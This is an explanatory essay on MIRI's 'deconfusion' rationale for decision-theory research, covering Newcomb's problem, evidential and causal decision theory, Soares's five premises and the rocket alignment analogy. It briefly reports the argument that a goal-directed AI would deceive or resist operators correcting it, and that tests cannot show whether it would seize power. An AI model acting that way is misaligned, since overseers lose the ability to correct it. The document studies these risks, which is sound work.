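# Deconfusion as MIRI's justification for research on decision theory

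## MIRI, the alignment problem and the basics of decision theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose stated purpose is to help prevent human extinction from advanced artificial intelligence. For some years most of its research was mathematical, including work on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice good given the chooser's beliefs and preferences. Its staff wrote papers on thought experiments involving a predictor who puts money in boxes, a game against an exact copy of oneself, and a blackmailer who has read the victim's source code. They justified this work as what they came to call "deconfusion", research meant to let people think about a topic without falling into nonsense. They did not expect AI developers to implement the resulting theories.

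### The institute and its researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original aim was to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that getting such a system to act on human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research towards that problem. It took its present name in 2013. According to the same account, it focused on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018, and its justification for research on decision theory took shape in those years. MIRI now argues that AI development should stop.

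A few people made most of MIRI's arguments. MIRI's *Our Team*, a page of staff biographies, presents Yudkowsky as a decision theorist whose work in mathematical logic shaped the research agenda. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, was a software engineer at Google before he joined. He became the main author of the agenda and wrote much of it with the mathematician Benya Fallenstein. Rob Bensinger, who joined in 2013, works on communications and wrote some of the plainest statements of MIRI's reasons. Scott Garrabrant has a doctorate in mathematics and was the lead author of a 2016 paper on how to assign probabilities to logical statements. Abram Demski came from computer science and was interested in the gaps in formal theories of rationality. Garrabrant and Demski both belonged to the team for agent foundations, MIRI's programme of mathematical research on reasoning and choice, until MIRI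 parted ways with the team in mid-2024 (MIRI 2024).

### The alignment problem

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reserved the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Their concern rested on an argument about incentives rather than on observations of machines that existed in 2014. They saw no reason why an artificial agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, should lust for power. But nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so an agent with almost any goal would have an incentive to acquire resources that people are already using, and to deceive or resist operators who tried to change its behaviour.

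Soares and Fallenstein also did not think testing would be enough. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program produced a circuit that used the tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts that seemed relevant. A far more capable system might find plans that its makers had never imagined, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted an explanation of why it should be expected to behave well, in addition to a record of good behaviour.

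MIRI's agenda split the problem into three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. Decision theory fell under the first question, along with research on how an agent can model a world that contains it, reason about facts it has not yet computed, and reason about agents more intelligent than itself.

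MIRI published its case for this research over roughly four years. The agenda came out in December 2014, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one of them on decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) published an extended version of that paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, which argued that the two standard theories of choice both fail as descriptions of an ideal decision-maker. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) then proposed a replacement in *Functional Decision Theory*. Much of the explicit defence dates from 2018, when Yudkowsky published a dialogue comparing alignment to rocketry, Garrabrant and Demski published a long write-up on agents that are part of the world they reason about, and Soares (2018) defined deconfusion in a strategy update. Several colleagues helped to write the update, so it comes close to an institutional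 statement.

### Expected utility and two ways of reading "if"

Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. If we give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0, a lottery ticket with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. If the traveller would be equally happy with this ticket and with a certain trip to Bangkok, then Bangkok also has a utility of ¾. The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4,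 and the traveller would make the same choices.

A lottery ticket has its odds printed on it, so to speak. Most actions do not, and the agent has to work out how likely each outcome would be if it took the action. For an action *a* and possible outcomes *o*, the rule then looks like this:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

Here U(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o*, P(*o* if *a*) is the probability of *o* supposing the agent does *a*, and Σ sums over all the outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the rival theories of choice as different interpretations of "if" in this formula, with the same utilities and summation.

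Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads the "if" as ordinary conditional probability, the kind that a statistician uses in asking how common lung disease is among smokers. The agent supposes that it has learned that it did *a*, and asks what else it would then expect to be true:

EDT: choose the *a* with the highest Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

In words, the rule is to choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that you perform it. Critics describe this as choosing the act that would be the best news.

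Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it would cause. A common way to formalize this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents a situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. His operation "do(*a*)" sets the act to *a*, removes the arrows leading into it from its causes, and recalculates only what lies downstream of the act.

CDT: choose the *a* with the highest Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

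Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal consequences. In the introduction to the 2021 *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Bensinger calls CDT the dominant theory among working decision theorists and evidential decision theory (EDT) its traditional rival.

The two readings usually agree, because in ordinary life the outcomes that go along with an act are mostly the ones it causes. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the readings differ. A sensible person can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. On the conditional reading, if we learn that this person took the $1 bill, we should suspect a good reason, perhaps that somebody nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000 each. On the second reading, if the person had taken the $1 bill instead of the $100 bill, with the rest of the world unchanged, they would have been $99 worse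 off. The second reading seems the relevant one for someone deciding which bill to pick up, and cases like this count in favour of CDT.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case on the other side is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Nozick named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it.

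An agent stands in front of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is inside.

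| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let each dollar count as one unit of utility, and let the predictor be equally reliable about both kinds of chooser. Under EDT the agent's own choice is strong evidence about the opaque box. Someone who takes one box should be 99% confident of finding it full, and someone who takes both should be 99% confident of finding it empty:

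One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a margin of $979,000. With these prizes, it would still do so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Under CDT the calculation starts from the fact that the box is already full or already empty. Call the probability that it is full *q*. The agent may have any opinion it likes about *q*, but the act does not cause the contents of the box, so *q* must be the same number in both sums:

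One-boxing: *q* × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 whatever the value of *q*. The table shows this without any probabilities, since the lower entry in each column is $1,000 larger than the upper one. Decision theorists call such an option dominant, and Nozick used the example to set the principle of choosing dominant options against that of maximising expected utility.

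Neither calculation contains an error, and the two camps agree about who ends up richer. People who reliably take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who reliably take both usually leave with a thousand. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the traditional defence of two-boxing is that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, which is bad luck for rational people but no argument against their choice. One-boxers find it odd to call a way of choosing rational when it predictably leaves its followers poorer.

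The figure of $990,000 also assumes that the agent learns something about the box from its own choice. In the 2021 exchange, Demski argued that an agent that can predict its own behaviour at least as well as the predictor can would get no further evidence from acting, and would in time learn to take both boxes under EDT too. Most discussions set this complication aside and treat EDT as the one-boxing theory.

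None of this looks much like work on preventing a catastrophe. Yet by 2018 Soares was writing that smarter-than-human AI was a likely cause of existential disaster, that haste was essential, and that the speed of progress in machine learning alarmed many at the institute. MIRI's researchers said they were not designing the rule by which a future AI would make its choices. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that a procedure which always identifies the best decision could not actually be run. They did want a description of the ideal that real systems might approximate, but they said its value was that it would demonstrate a full understanding of the problem. In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger wrote that MIRI was not doing this work to make AI systems "decision-theoretic", whatever that would involve. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, said that without the concept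 of deconfusion, the institute's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". This raises the question of why people who feared a catastrophe and thought time was short spent years on theories of choice that they did not expect any AI system to use.

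## What deconfusion means and how the argument runs

Soares gave MIRI's justification in the 2018 strategy update. He thought nobody could yet state the alignment problem precisely because the necessary concepts were still muddled, and that someone had to clarify them before powerful AI arrived. He used "deconfusion" to mean, roughly, making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He found the idea hard to explain and relied heavily on examples.

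### Infinity, electromagnetism and the AI debates of 1998

When Soares was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to leave 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he could think about infinity coherently, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since then.

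Cantor gave a meaning to "the same size" that does not depend on counting to the end. Two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members with nothing left over on either side. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the numbers 9, 10, 11 and so on, and pair each *n* in the first collection with *n* + 8 in the second:

1 ↔ 9, 2 ↔ 10, 3 ↔ 11, …, *n* ↔ *n* + 8, …

Every number in the first collection has exactly one partner in the second, and every number *m* in the second has exactly one partner, *m* − 8, in the first. The two collections are therefore the same size, even though the first contains everything in the second plus the numbers 1 to 8. "8 plus infinity is infinity" need only mean that adding eight members to an infinite collection of this kind leaves its size unchanged.

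The subtraction goes wrong for a related reason. If we take 9 and every number after it away from the counting numbers, eight numbers remain. If we take away all the counting numbers, none remain, and if we take away only the even ones, infinitely many remain. We removed a collection of the same infinite size each time, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single value, and we can't subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. The puzzle arose because people believed both that a whole is bigger than any of its parts and that collections which pair off exactly are equal in size. These ideas conflict only for infinite collections, and even a clever person who hasn't noticed this will keep running into contradictions.

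Soares argued that one person's deconfusion can be passed on to others, who can then think clearly without repeating the original work. He did not claim to be as able as Cantor or the best mathematicians of 1700.

His next two examples are about people who had good intuitions but could not pass them on. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena, but he could convey the intuitions that guided him only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday and, as Soares tells it, put the content into three lines of mathematics. (Maxwell's 1865 paper actually had twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside condensed to the familiar four some twenty years later.) Archimedes reached useful results in what we now call calculus nearly two thousand years before anyone turned it into a method that students could learn. Soares believed that in both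 cases the field began to build "properly and quickly" only after someone had formalised the intuitions. Both cases also show that a gifted person can do a lot before then, as Faraday did when he made a working electric motor long before Maxwell's equations existed.

The last example is closer to MIRI's own work. According to Soares, conversations about the risks of AI in 1998 tended to go in circles, and even people who became serious thinkers on the subject, including Yudkowsky and Salamon, said things that now sound confused. His examples include the claims that the economy is already superintelligent, that one could just unplug a dangerous machine, and that an AI smart enough to kill everyone would be smart enough to see that it shouldn't. Another was that nothing could be dangerously smarter than a human because humans are Turing-complete, meaning that a person with unlimited time and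 paper could carry out any computation. This confuses what someone could work out eventually with what they can work out in the time available. A player who needs a thousand years to go through a chess program's calculations by hand will still lose the game. By 2018, Soares wrote, a fourteen-year-old could avoid these confusions by reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

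Whether deconfusion has happened is harder to tell here than with infinity, where anyone can check the pairing. In 2018, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that an AI intelligent enough to cause a catastrophe would also understand the nuances of the goals people gave it. Rice and Manheim (2022) cite him in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, a survey of the debate over MIRI's research. Soares would probably see this as a mistake from 1998 that confuses understanding what people want with wanting it too, whereas Pinker offered it as an argument. Soares also believed that machine learning researchers began to take AI risk seriously only after the main people warning about it had become less confused. That may be so, but machine learning also started to work remarkably well in the same years, which could have had the same effect.

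### The argument in five premises

Soares made his case in prose, with many qualifications. Its main steps are these:

1. Smarter-than-human AI will bring enormous powers of optimisation to bear on the world, and the greater those powers are, the more precisely people must aim them.
2. Today's concepts of "optimisation" and "aiming" cannot support that precision, even in the hands of researchers who care a great deal about safety.
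3. People can nevertheless build such AI without better concepts, as evolution built brains without any.
4. People can improve the concepts by working on them directly.
5. The insights come one after another, and some cannot come until others have matured, so the work has to start well before the AI arrives.

Much of the urgency comes from the third premise, that people could build powerful AI without first understanding optimisation and aiming. If they couldn't, the understanding would arrive along with the AI, and there would be little reason to hurry.

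### Aiming strong optimisation

Optimising here means searching through possibilities for ones that score highly by some standard. If the standard is slightly wrong, a weak search still mostly finds ordinary solutions and the error does little harm, but a strong search can find extreme solutions that score highly and completely fail to do what the standard's maker intended. Bird and Layzell's makeshift radio is a small example of a solution nobody anticipated.

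In MIRI's *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition…"* (2023), Soares expected the first artificial minds to be a tangle of makeshift parts with no separate component that holds a goal. What such a mind ended up doing would depend on how it settled its internal conflicts as it reflected on itself. The word "aiming" suggests that the only difficulty is putting the right goal into a slot, but Soares thought developers would first have to build an AI that had a stable goal at all. He thought this would take a mastery of cognition that they were very unlikely to acquire by simply trying to make a mind work. He had often asked people how to design an AI that maximises diamonds, and they would propose training methods that might make a system care a little about diamonds in some situations. He thought this missed the point of the exercise, which was to get a mind that cleanly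 pursues one thing.

Soares explained why he doubts that trial and error can correct a bad aim in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, also from 2023. Suppose a country is considering making Bob its dictator, and first makes him mock dictator of his town to see whether he abuses his power. The townspeople can still beat him up or take the job away, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he will do once he can give orders to the army. Testing an AI in a laboratory has the same weakness, since the system does not really have the option of seizing power. Predicting how it will behave in the world from such a test therefore depends on a theory of how it thinks.

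The first premise would lose much of its force if people could get what they want from AI without relying so heavily on its aim. Joe Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a critique of a central argument in a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes a path on which developers control both the options and the motivations of increasingly powerful AIs well enough to put them to work. If the options are narrow enough, a rough aim may do. MIRI was not asking for perfection either. In 2018, Soares hoped to work on the basic alignment problems of getting a system to perform limited tasks, which did not include everything needed for a fully autonomous AI acting on humanity's behalf. The dispute is therefore about how much precision a useful but limited system requires, and the 2018 update contains no estimate of that.

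### Reasoning about a Go board and reasoning about the world

Soares supported the second premise partly with his own experience. He wrote that if someone pressed him to explain "optimisation" or "aiming", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense, and he took this as a sign that he was still confused. He then gave an example of a question he could not state properly.

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016. Neither would be likely to take over the world even on an enormous computer, partly because each reasons only about positions on a board. Some of the difficulties of alignment therefore seem to begin only when a system is "reasoning about the real world", and Soares asked what that phrase means.

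It cannot mean that the possibilities the system considers literally include reality as it is, because ancient humans reasoned well about the world without any idea that physical equations describe it. It could mean that the system must build internal models that are in some sense small representations of the whole of reality, but then it is not obvious why the badly mistaken model of a hunter-gatherer who thinks spirits fill the forest should count as one when a chessboard does not. Soares suspected that all of these questions were confused. He was trying to point at something that kept him from stating part of the alignment problem.

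The distinction could matter to a developer. Suppose a chess program learns from its records that human opponents blunder more often late at night, and starts prolonging its evening games. It still processes only moves and clock times, but it now uses a fact about people. Anyone who had judged the program safe because it "only reasons about the board" would want to know whether that was still true, but couldn't tell because the phrase is too vague.

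MIRI may have caused some of the confusion itself. In a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the update, John Maxwell pointed out that machine learning researchers almost always use "optimisation" in the mathematical sense of finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI used the word both for this and for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common and that their algorithms were often quite different.

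This criticism is fair, and drawing the distinction is itself a bit of deconfusion. But it doesn't settle Soares's question. He wanted to know when training, which is optimisation in the mathematical sense, produces a system that optimises in the other sense, and what that system optimises for. Having a separate word for each sense makes this question easier to ask.

A more serious objection is that people may not need a definition at all. Doctors cure patients without an agreed definition of health. Soares concluded that a term could not support the precision needed because he could not explain it without risking nonsense. That conclusion does not follow without some account of how much precision the engineering will require.

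### Building without understanding

The third premise has the most direct support. Evolution produced general intelligence by hill-climbing (making small changes and keeping the ones that help), without any model of what it was doing. Soares also drew a second lesson from evolution. It selected genes for how well they spread, but the brains it produced pursue other things that went along with reproduction in the ancestral environment. People enjoy ice cream and video games and use birth control. He feared the same result from gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. Developers might select a system for being good at one task and get one that is internally pursuing another.

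Five years later, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he made the first point without appealing to evolution. He wrote that AI researchers had once tried and failed to develop a working theory of cognition, and that the field had moved on to training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. He credited interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, with laying a foundation for a future science of minds, but the fastest way to build more powerful systems did not seem to him to require it.

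In his 2018 comment on decision theory, Bensinger used a comparison with probability to explain what understanding AI would add, even if people can build it without that understanding. With enough trial and error, somebody might build a machine that reasons well under uncertainty without knowing any probability theory, as evolution did when it produced humans. But the builders would be "flying blind". They could not tell in advance which kinds of design were promising, predict whether a proposed design would be safe, or find the root cause when something went wrong.

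An example shows what probability theory adds. Suppose a program interprets tests for a disease that one person in a thousand has. The test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Among a thousand people we should expect one true positive and about fifty false ones, so a person who tests positive has roughly a 2% chance of being ill. A program tuned by trial and error might report 95%. Its builders would eventually notice the false alarms and could correct the figure for this disease. Someone who knew probability theory would see that the program doesn't account for how common a disease is, and that it will make the same mistake with every rare disease, including those nobody has tried it on yet.

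Bensinger thought that AI developers were in this position with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something that may be false were true. Any system that weighs its options has to reason about actions it will not take, and nobody had a good account of how such reasoning should work. A MIRI researcher made a similar point about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet worked out, in a reply published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The researcher wrote that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on formal logic, but that any generally intelligent system would have to handle uncertainty without being able to deduce most of the consequences of what it knew. The researcher argued that a theory of how to do this would make it easier to design systems that people understand.

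Bensinger's comparison, which asks readers to imagine lacking probability theory, shows how a theory can be useful to people who never implement it. Its weakness is that we already have probability theory and know how well it works, while MIRI was looking for a theory that might not exist in so neat a form. Soares said that most of his colleagues did not expect solutions to the alignment problem to compress nearly as well as calculus or Maxwell's equations.

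### Whether direct work can succeed in time

To support the fourth premise, Soares cited, besides Faraday and Archimedes, Cauchy's reconstruction of real analysis, the slow acceptance of complex numbers, and the restatement of Newton's mechanics by Lagrange and Hamilton. He also listed some of MIRI's own results, such as functional decision theory and a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. He argued that his colleagues shared a taste for foundational questions, and that the deep learning boom made 2018 an unusually good time for such work because a field produces ideas when things in it are starting to work.

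The historical list contains only successes, so it shows that muddled intuitions have sometimes become exact theories, but not how often. Faraday could also test his intuitions on magnets and coils, whereas in 2018 nobody had a smarter-than-human AI to experiment on. MIRI had noticed the lack of experiments. Its new research directions that year involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions, although Soares said the evidence of progress still came mostly from abstract arguments.

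Even if direct work can improve the concepts, mathematics may not be the best kind. Rice and Manheim report the objection that research on the safety of existing machine learning systems also makes people less confused, and that cognitive psychology might too.

The fifth premise is that the research must start early because some steps can't be done in parallel. If clarity about aiming requires three insights, each of which depends on the one before, and each takes a capable group four years, the work takes twelve years. Extra researchers may shorten a step, but they can't start on the third insight before the second exists. If powerful AI is ten years away, the group should have started two years ago to finish in time.

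Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the economic reasoning behind this for research in general. A second factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing, because a second copy of an idea is worth very little. More researchers speed up research only to the extent that they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Epoch is interested in how this would limit AI systems that do AI research. Such bottlenecks would also delay powerful AI, leaving more time for work on alignment.

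Soares called it likely that work on alignment is serial, but he inferred this from the way deconfusion seemed to go, not from any measurement. In the same update, he also advertised for software engineers, saying that MIRI's new directions could turn many engineers' hours into progress, whereas the older work had needed a rare kind of mathematician. The two statements are compatible if engineers shorten the steps. Still, the more adding people can speed up an insight, the weaker the reason for starting very early.

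The premise also implies that starting at once may still be too late, if the insights must come in sequence and the deadline is near. In 2018 Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI and its new recruits could resolve enough confusion in time. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* he no longer considered it feasible to finish the work on alignment before AI became dangerously capable, barring an unusually impressive theoretical triumph. He now expected that learning how AI systems work would make them more powerful before it made them safer. He did not think AI systems could solve the timing problem by doing the alignment research, because they would be able to help make AI more capable long before they could do that research. He now recommended stopping AI development. Someone can accept all five premises and reach the same conclusion, because the premises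 establish that the concepts are needed but not whether anyone will have them in time.

The premises are also not about decision theory. To justify research on Newcomb's problem, MIRI needed the further claims that choice is one of the topics on which the concepts fail, and that puzzles about predictors and copies reveal the failure. It also needed developers to use the clearer concepts once they existed.

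### Four claims about what the research is for

People who argued about this research often had different claims in mind. MIRI's agent foundations programme was also called "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD), and Rice and Manheim found four separate cases for it. Issa Rice had posted an earlier version online, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), and several of the people concerned replied in the comments.

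Two of the cases differ in how many AI systems the theory has to cover. One ambition is a theory that lets us understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how at least one advanced AI system will act, presumably one that people have designed to be understandable. A much greater ambition is a theory that does this for every advanced AI system, whoever built it and however opaque it is.

| Case | What the research has to produce | Systems for which P(*x*) must hold | Is alignment hopeless without it? |
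|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding that is useful for safety | None in particular | No |
| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about agency, with or without an exact theory | None in particular | Yes |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | At least one | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory that can take any agent and predict roughly what it will do | Every one | Yes |

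Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, made the case from incidental utility. In *On the purposes of decision theory research* he wrote that the research helps people understand how a flawed decision procedure might cause an AI to fail, and that it bears on old puzzles such as free will. He was not optimistic that anyone would solve decision theory definitively, and he did not compare the research with other ways of spending the time. He did find decision theory more tractable than most philosophy, because a proposed solution has to deal with many problems at once, which makes progress easier to recognize. This case is easy to defend, but it gives a funder no reason to prefer decision theory to anything else. Another objection is that the research could do net harm by making AI more capable. Rice and Manheim note that Dai raised this objection himself and at one point gave it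 as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

Soares, Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Demski each made the deconfusion case, which is the conclusion of the five premises above. It does not require a finished theory. Demski said, "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world", and worked on agent foundations because he was still confused even after accepting that. He thought AI safety work was fairly hopeless while the confusion was so deep. Yudkowsky expected that the techniques people could carry over into a safe AI would have very simple cores, explainable in about three paragraphs. He expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were open.

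Precise specification has fewer clear adherents. Demski expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, though he did not say he was working towards it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that creating artificial general intelligence would take enough mastery of rationality to build a rational agent "out of toothpicks and rubber bands", but he was talking about AI research as a whole. The 2018 update also comes close to this case in places. One of the new directions Soares described was a search for entirely new foundations for optimisation, designed from the start to be transparent and easy to align. That is a plan to build something, and it helps only if developers use the result.

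Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who made the prediction case, although some critics seemed to attribute it to the institute. When riceissa asked which description was right, Bensinger replied that deconfusion and precise specification sounded roughly correct. He did not think people could get a theory for predicting arbitrary agents in the critical period when general AI is new. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher outside MIRI, said he was mainly working towards prediction and expected the problem to be directly solvable. He did not think this case was necessary for the research to be the highest priority.

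Vanessa Kosoy, who also does mathematical work on alignment, thought prediction too ambitious. She cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can always decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Wentworth wanted something looser than a method that is always right about every program. His model was statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the behaviour of a gas that they could never calculate particle by particle. Kosoy's comment leaves room for that if there are some constraints on how the agent is built.

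Evidence against one of the four cases may leave the others intact. A proof that no theory could predict arbitrary neural networks would weaken the case for Wentworth's programme but not Bensinger's argument. If good reasoning is inherently messy, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suspected, the case for precise specification would be weaker, but people might still become less confused about messy reasoning. The deconfusion case is harder to refute than either of those cases, partly because it is more modest. Rohin Shah, a critic of the programme, argued that it may be too modest. He thought people can learn from an inexact theory about whatever it directly describes, but that it becomes unreliable when they have to extend it from agents in general to machine learning, and then to the AI they actually build. He made an exception for one of Soares's examples from 1998, saying it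 was important to clear up "we could just unplug it" because that remark is directly about the safety of AI.

Richard Ngo, another critic, accepted more of the case than Shah did. He was "very excited" about conceptual work and deconfusion, and hoped for inexact theories of rationality and intelligence. But he doubted that exact technical research was the way to get them, and would have preferred MIRI to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

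## The rocket analogy and Newtonian mechanics

MIRI's fullest illustration of how exact mathematics might make people less confused is a story about rockets. In the story, people have learned by trial and error to get a rocket off the ground, but they have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws of motion. They want to land on the Moon, and a small group of mathematicians is working on problems about cannonballs.

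Yudkowsky thought of the rocket analogy and drafted it as a dialogue. Soares turned an early draft into an essay, MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, published on 31 December 2015. Yudkowsky published the dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, in 2018. He built it on an earlier talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, where he cited lessons from NASA and cryptography among his reasons for expecting alignment to be difficult.

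### Getting to space and getting to the Moon

Soares used the story to separate three jobs that people were calling AI safety. Safety engineers make sure the rocket's materials can take the stress of a launch and the crew can escape if something fails. Their counterparts in AI make software easier to inspect, or make it fail gracefully when given hostile input. Target selection means choosing where on the Moon to land, or, for AI, what to use a powerful system for. Alignment theory means plotting a route, or, for AI, finding out how anyone could direct a powerful system towards any specific goal. Soares thought the first two jobs were attracting plenty of new interest but alignment theory was not.

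He imagined a civilisation that reaches space after many years of trial and error, and only then discovers that reaching a particular place takes more than reaching space. Its experts might still understand mechanics on the ground. People who lived under permanent cloud, for example, might know very well how bodies fall but not that the same laws hold in the sky. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* makes the same claim without rockets, stating that aligned systems have theoretical prerequisites "over and above" those of misaligned ones.

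In the dialogue, a sceptic called Alfonso questions Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute. Beth worries that if someone points a rocket's nose at the Moon and presses the launch button, the rocket will not arrive there, whether Google or North Korea launches it. The newspapers in their world worry instead that spaceplanes will attack cities or be possessed by evil spirits from the heavens.

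Alfonso finds this hard to believe. He suggests that the pilot could keep the Moon in view and correct the course, or aim at where the Moon will be when the rocket arrives. He asks why Beth's institute isn't studying the Moon through telescopes, and why it writes about cannons when rockets won't be fired from them. Beth keeps telling him that he is connecting her mathematics too directly to rocket design. She is trying to become less confused, not advising engineers. She chose an imaginary cannon because people already have good mathematics for cannons, whereas they can't yet prove that a realistic rocket won't fly round the Earth in a square.

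She also denies that she wants mathematical certainty. Alfonso suspects her of trying to raise the chance of success from 99% to 100%, and she replies that the present chance is roughly zero. A theorem about a rocket in a perfect vacuum would not guarantee a landing, but someone who had the theorem could add steering jets and might succeed. Simplified problems also let people find each other's mistakes. If a design is precise enough, one person can claim that it will behave a certain way and another can show that it won't. The inventor of an enormous, vague flowchart can always deny that the rocket would behave as a critic predicts.

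### What the parts of the story stand for

Most of the details correspond to something in MIRI's work or in the debate about it:

| In the story | In AI |
|---|---|
| Fins, strong materials and escape systems | Safety engineering |
| Telescopes and maps of the Moon | Deciding what to use a powerful AI for |
| A cannonball circling a perfectly round Earth with no air | Simplified mathematical models of agents |
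| "Tiling positions": the ball keeps returning to where it started | "Tiling agents": an agent builds successors it can trust, and they do the same |
| "Logical undiscreteness": getting from changing accelerations to positions | Logical uncertainty |
| "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel", by cannon | "Good Old-Fashioned AI", which relied on explicit rules and logic |
| Hitting the Moon if fuel and wind were no concern | Programming an enormously powerful computer to make as much diamond as possible |

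The problem of tiling agents arises when an AI can write a better version of itself. Suppose it will do so only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will also act on proofs, including ones the old version hasn't found, so the old version can't check every result and needs a general guarantee that whatever the new version's method of proof proves is true. A theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about itself. An agent that insists on such proofs can therefore approve only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, and their successors would have to be weaker again.

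The cannonball has no such difficulty. After looking for a deeper correspondence, one reader of the dialogue decided that "tiling" was a pun. Beth could have learned about trajectories from any curved path, even one that didn't repeat, whereas an AI that improves itself seems to need trust in its successors.

The comparison between undiscreteness and logical uncertainty is closer. Beth's colleagues can't work out a position from a changing acceleration, which is what integral calculus is for. A dropped stone gains 9.81 metres per second of speed every second. Someone who can handle only constant speeds could estimate how far it falls in the first second by cutting that second into ten steps, pretending that the stone moves throughout each step at the speed it had when the step began, and adding up the distances. Ten steps give a total of 4.41 metres, a hundred give 4.86, and a thousand give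 4.90. The totals approach 4.905 metres, which calculus gives directly as ½ × 9.81 × 1².

Without calculus, the researchers can discuss only straight routes, and the route they think leads to the Moon leads somewhere else. Alfonso misplaces the problem when he imagines pilots in despair because they have run out of tiny vectors to add up. Soares made the same point about logical uncertainty. Existing theories of rational agents assumed that an agent knows every consequence of what it knows. No real machine does, so people could not use those theories to analyse practical designs. This was his concern, rather than an AI that causes a disaster by mishandling mathematics. He conceded in a footnote that a better theory might also make AI more capable, since calculus helps people build rockets as well as steer them.

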